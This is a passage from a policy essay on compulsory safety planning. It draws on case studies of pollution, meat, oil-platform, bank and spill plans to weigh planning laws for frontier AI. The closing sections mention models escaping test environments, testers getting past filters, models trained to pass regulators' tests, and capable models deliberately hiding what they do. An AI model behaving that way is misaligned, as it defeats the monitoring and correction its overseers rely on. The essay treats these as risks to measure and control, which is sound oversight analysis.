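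Making firms carry out their plans can also discourage them from looking for problems. Suppose the factory's study also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would make it fix for $2 million. The expected gain becomes:

E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The factory would now refuse even a free study. If the law requires the study, the factory still has a reason to keep it shallow or hide the findings. A frontier developer whose framework commits it to fixing whatever it discovers has the same reason not to look for unfamiliar dangers.

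### The 14 states that required pollution plans

The best measurement of the effects of compulsory planning comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that made manufacturers plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country.

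She compared plants by how much their releases changed over time, rather than by how clean they were. If a covered plant's releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 while a similar plant's in another state fell from 100 to 80, the law could account for at most 20 of the 40 tonnes. This method removes the effect of national trends, such as cleaner technology that every plant was adopting.

Plants under planning laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical, instead of only treating the waste. Later accounts of the study usually put the extra reduction at roughly 30 per cent and its duration at about six years. The effect may have been temporary because plants identified the cheap improvements in their first plans and found little to add in later ones.

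The result could be biased because the 14 states chose to pass these laws, and a state that cares enough about pollution to do so may also enforce its other rules more strictly. Massachusetts attributed an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s partly to its act, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable programme also saw better-than-average declines.

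Reporting rules could also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose plants must report a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 stops reporting, so its recorded releases fall to zero although it still pollutes. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller found that this effect might account for up to 40 per cent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. The effect is less likely to distort Bennear's comparison, because plants in other states could also drop below federal reporting thresholds. Her comparison would still overstate the benefit if the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to drop below them.

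The plants also reported their own figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate paper on pollution planning, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

The direction of Bennear's finding is credible because she had a large sample and a real comparison group, but the size of the effect is less certain. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, considered four empirical studies and thought management-based strategies deserved more use but were unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main means of environmental protection.

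### Safer meat from deficient plans

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to write a plan based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and identifies the points where it can control the danger, such as cooking. For each point, it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff must do if a check fails. AI safety frameworks have a similar if-then structure.

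*Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons do not rule out other causes.

The plans were often poor. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. The department also tested meat against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so even plants with bad plans had to meet those limits. The testing may therefore have produced much of the benefit that supporters of planning attribute to the plans.

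Inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they had been trained to inspect carcasses by sight and smell. In the terms used for AI, they could do a compliance audit but not an adequacy assessment. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing every plan could take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration had even less capacity. It visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running.

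### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The platform had a written system to stop staff from starting equipment under repair. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that staff had not followed it properly, and that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. Many of those who died had waited in the accommodation block for instructions but received none.

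Britain then required the operator of each platform to write a safety case, identifying the major hazards and showing how it controlled them. A platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted its case, and crews must practise evacuation. No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale. Safety cases weren't the only reason, since other reforms also followed the fire. They were also helped by the fact that engineers understood how oil and gas burn, the regulator could refuse permission, and small leaks gave warning of larger failures.

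A safety case failed to prevent the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The case was recent and should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as documenting that belief and left many hazards unresolved.

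Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" instead, so that writers would look for danger rather than evidence of safety. His warning applies to the safety cases that OpenAI now uses for training runs. A developer that has released many models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake as the Nimrod team, especially if the people who write the case expect the model to be approved.

### Bank plans that regulators rejected

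After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest American banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how a bank could fail without a public rescue. Regulators can reject a plan that is not credible.

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. They explained what was wrong and gave the banks until October to fix it. Four did, but Wells Fargo did not, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It submitted an acceptable plan the following year.

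California's Attorney General has no comparable power over a developer with a weak framework. Under the banking rules, regulators can also start by limiting a bank's growth and tighten the restrictions later, so they don't have to choose between a small fine and a complete shutdown. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep selling its current model but forbid it to train a larger one until it improved its plan.

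The rejections show that a regulator can force companies to write better plans, but those plans are untested, since none of the five banks has failed. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Officials may abandon a plan in a crisis if they doubt it will work or fear what happens if it doesn't.

### The Gulf of Mexico spill plans

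The American regulator for offshore drilling had approved BP's regional spill response plan before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. The plan included walruses among the Gulf of Mexico's sensitive wildlife, although none live there, and listed a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert contact. Other oil companies had filed plans with much of the same text.

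The plan's serious fault was its claim that BP and its contractors could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released about 60,000 barrels a day at most, roughly an eighth of that, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3 per cent of the oil over the whole spill. The claimed figure was the equipment's theoretical capacity, and nobody had shown that crews could come close to it at sea.

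The power to reject a plan is therefore of little use if the regulator doesn't test the plan's claims. An official could have caught the mistaken reference to walruses by reading the plan carefully, but would have needed a realistic exercise to discover that the recovery figure was wrong.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described this kind of plan a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which argued that organisations facing disasters they know little about still produce detailed plans, because governments and the public expect them to be in control. He called these plans "fantasy documents". The planners are not necessarily lying. They often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, as American officials did when they planned for nuclear war with methods developed for floods and storms.

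Clarke's argument applies most strongly where a company has no experience of the event it is planning for, cannot rehearse it and has to reassure someone before it can continue. It doesn't apply to a meat plant's plan for *Salmonella*, because the plant deals with *Salmonella* every week and soon finds out if its controls don't work.

The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to have mattered.

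| Case | Hazard well understood | Measurable results | Power to reject the plan | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution plans | Yes | Yes, though self-reported | Limited; in Massachusetts an authorised planner certified each plan | Part of ordinary work | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| Meat and poultry | Mostly | Yes | Inspectors could find violations later | Part of ordinary work | Less contamination, but many poor plans |
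| British oil platforms | Yes | Partly, through leaks and small fires | Yes | Evacuation drills | No comparable disaster since |
| Nimrod aircraft | Yes, but the authors missed it | Hardly | Reviewers did not challenge it enough | Little use against a fire in flight | 14 deaths |
| American bank plans | Partly | No, unless a bank fails | Yes, and regulators used it | Limited | Better plans, not yet used |
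| Gulf spill plans | Partly | Not before a large spill | Yes, but the regulator approved them | Not at the necessary scale | The response failed |

Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as the successful ones usually met several. The evidence is strongest for measurable results, because they helped at meat plants even when the plans were deficient. A reviewer's power to reject plans made a clear difference in banking but not in the Gulf, where the regulator did not use it well.

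### The case for planning rules in AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed rules to work as the main form of regulation. They would require companies to look for risks, plan how to control them and keep people supervising the technology throughout its life. As evidence that this can work, they cite Bennear's study and a fall in foodborne illness after regulators required food safety plans.

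One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the human driver was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

Coglianese and Lazer's argument about variety is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. It suits a law that covers cancer screening, hiring software and cars, but SB 53 covers a handful of companies that build similar models by similar methods. That makes common technical rules more practical than they would be for thousands of food plants. The better argument for planning is that AI technology changes quickly, which Coglianese and Lazer also count as making an industry hard to standardise.

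Frontier AI also meets most of the other conditions for planning in Stavins and Miller's report. They expect planning to cost less than other kinds of regulation when a risk is hard to measure, its size is uncertain and officials would struggle to gather the information needed for a conventional rule. All three are true of frontier AI. But these conditions show only that the alternatives are difficult, and a problem can be so poorly understood that planning doesn't work well either.

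Coglianese and Crum are closer than they may seem to critics such as ARI, which wants binding government standards. They accept fixed rules where the right response is already clear, and would allow one requiring a chatbot to offer crisis line details when a user asks how to harm himself. They also warn that companies will treat planning as a formality unless regulators supervise them, and call for some form of auditing. If an AI tool has already caused problems, they would consider requiring the company to get the regulator's approval for its plan. By that reasoning, California should have more power over OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face breach than SB 53 gives it.

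### Harms too rare to count

Most of the harms that Coglianese and Crum discuss, such as car crashes and biased hiring, happen often enough for someone to notice whether a plan is working. Planning laws for frontier AI are meant to prevent catastrophes that may never have happened before.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, and a planning law cuts it to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without one is:

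- without the law: 0.98¹⁰ = 82 per cent
- with the law: 0.99¹⁰ = 90 per cent

Ten quiet years would therefore be likely with or without the law, and Congress could learn almost nothing from them about whether the law worked, even though it had halved the risk. Bennear could measure a much smaller change because she had data on thousands of plants that released chemicals every year.

After a leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required firms to plan against chemical accidents. Coglianese and Lazer report that the chemical industry's damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. This is weak evidence for the rules, because half of that decade had passed before the first of the two federal rules appeared in 1992. The second dates from 1996.

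An AI regulator would have to rely on smaller events, as food inspectors do when they test for bacteria instead of waiting for people to fall ill. It could count how often models escape test environments and how often outside testers get past filters, and measure how long staff take to stop a runaway model. A developer that improved its monitoring might find more escapes and appear more dangerous than a rival that barely monitored its models, so the regulator would need to inspect the logs instead of relying on the reported total.

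A good proxy must also be connected to the harm it stands for. *Salmonella* in meat makes people ill, so less of it is better. But nobody yet knows how far a lower rate of minor escapes reduces the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. A developer might also train its models to pass the regulator's tests without making them safer in other situations.

### A few developers instead of thousands of plants

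A law that improves the average factory can greatly reduce pollution even if some firms ignore it, but much of the catastrophic risk from AI may come from the most careless developer. Robert Kagan's research on pulp and paper mills, which Coglianese and Nash describe, found management styles ranging from "true believers", who looked for ways to do more than the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic duties.

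Suppose four careful AI developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 1 in 100 chance. The combined risk is about 14 in 1,000. A planning law that halves the risk at only the four careful companies reduces the total to 12, while one that halves it at only the fifth reduces the total to 9. A planning law therefore has to change what the company least inclined to plan well does, and vague duties are least likely to achieve that.

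The small number of developers makes supervision easier, though. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada, whose regulator has more resources, approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States does not. American officials would have had to review thousands of food safety plans, but an AI regulator might have five or ten. In 2016, bank regulators reviewed eight large plans and found enough wrong with five to send them back.

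Banking is the closest of these industries to frontier AI in the number of companies and the damage a failure can do. But bank regulators had seen banks fail, and they could judge a plan using accounts, capital ratios and many years of experience. An AI regulator with the same power to reject plans would lack that knowledge, and would have to judge a plan for loss of control without an agreed way to measure the danger.

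Meat plants change slowly enough for a plan to stay useful while inspectors work through a backlog, but an AI developer's plan could be out of date within months. A regulator that had approved the plan would need to review it again whenever a model gained an important new ability or the developer changed the plan, as well as on fixed dates.

Clarke's warning applies less to the parts of an AI plan that deal with problems companies already understand and can rehearse, such as theft, poor isolation of test environments and staff who cannot reach the person in charge. In an unannounced drill, a regulator could tell Larkfield that someone had stolen its model's weights, then time how long staff took to trace the breach and cut off access. It could also ask Larkfield to shut down every copy of a model that its own programmers depend on, and check whether the company found them all. SB 53 does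 not require drills like these.

Plans for handling a highly capable model that deliberately hides what it is doing are much closer to Clarke's fantasy documents. Developers can test current models for early signs of this behavior, but they cannot rehearse the full event with a system that does not exist yet. A regulator should give more weight to evidence of what a company's staff could detect and stop today than to a confident account of how the company would control such a model.
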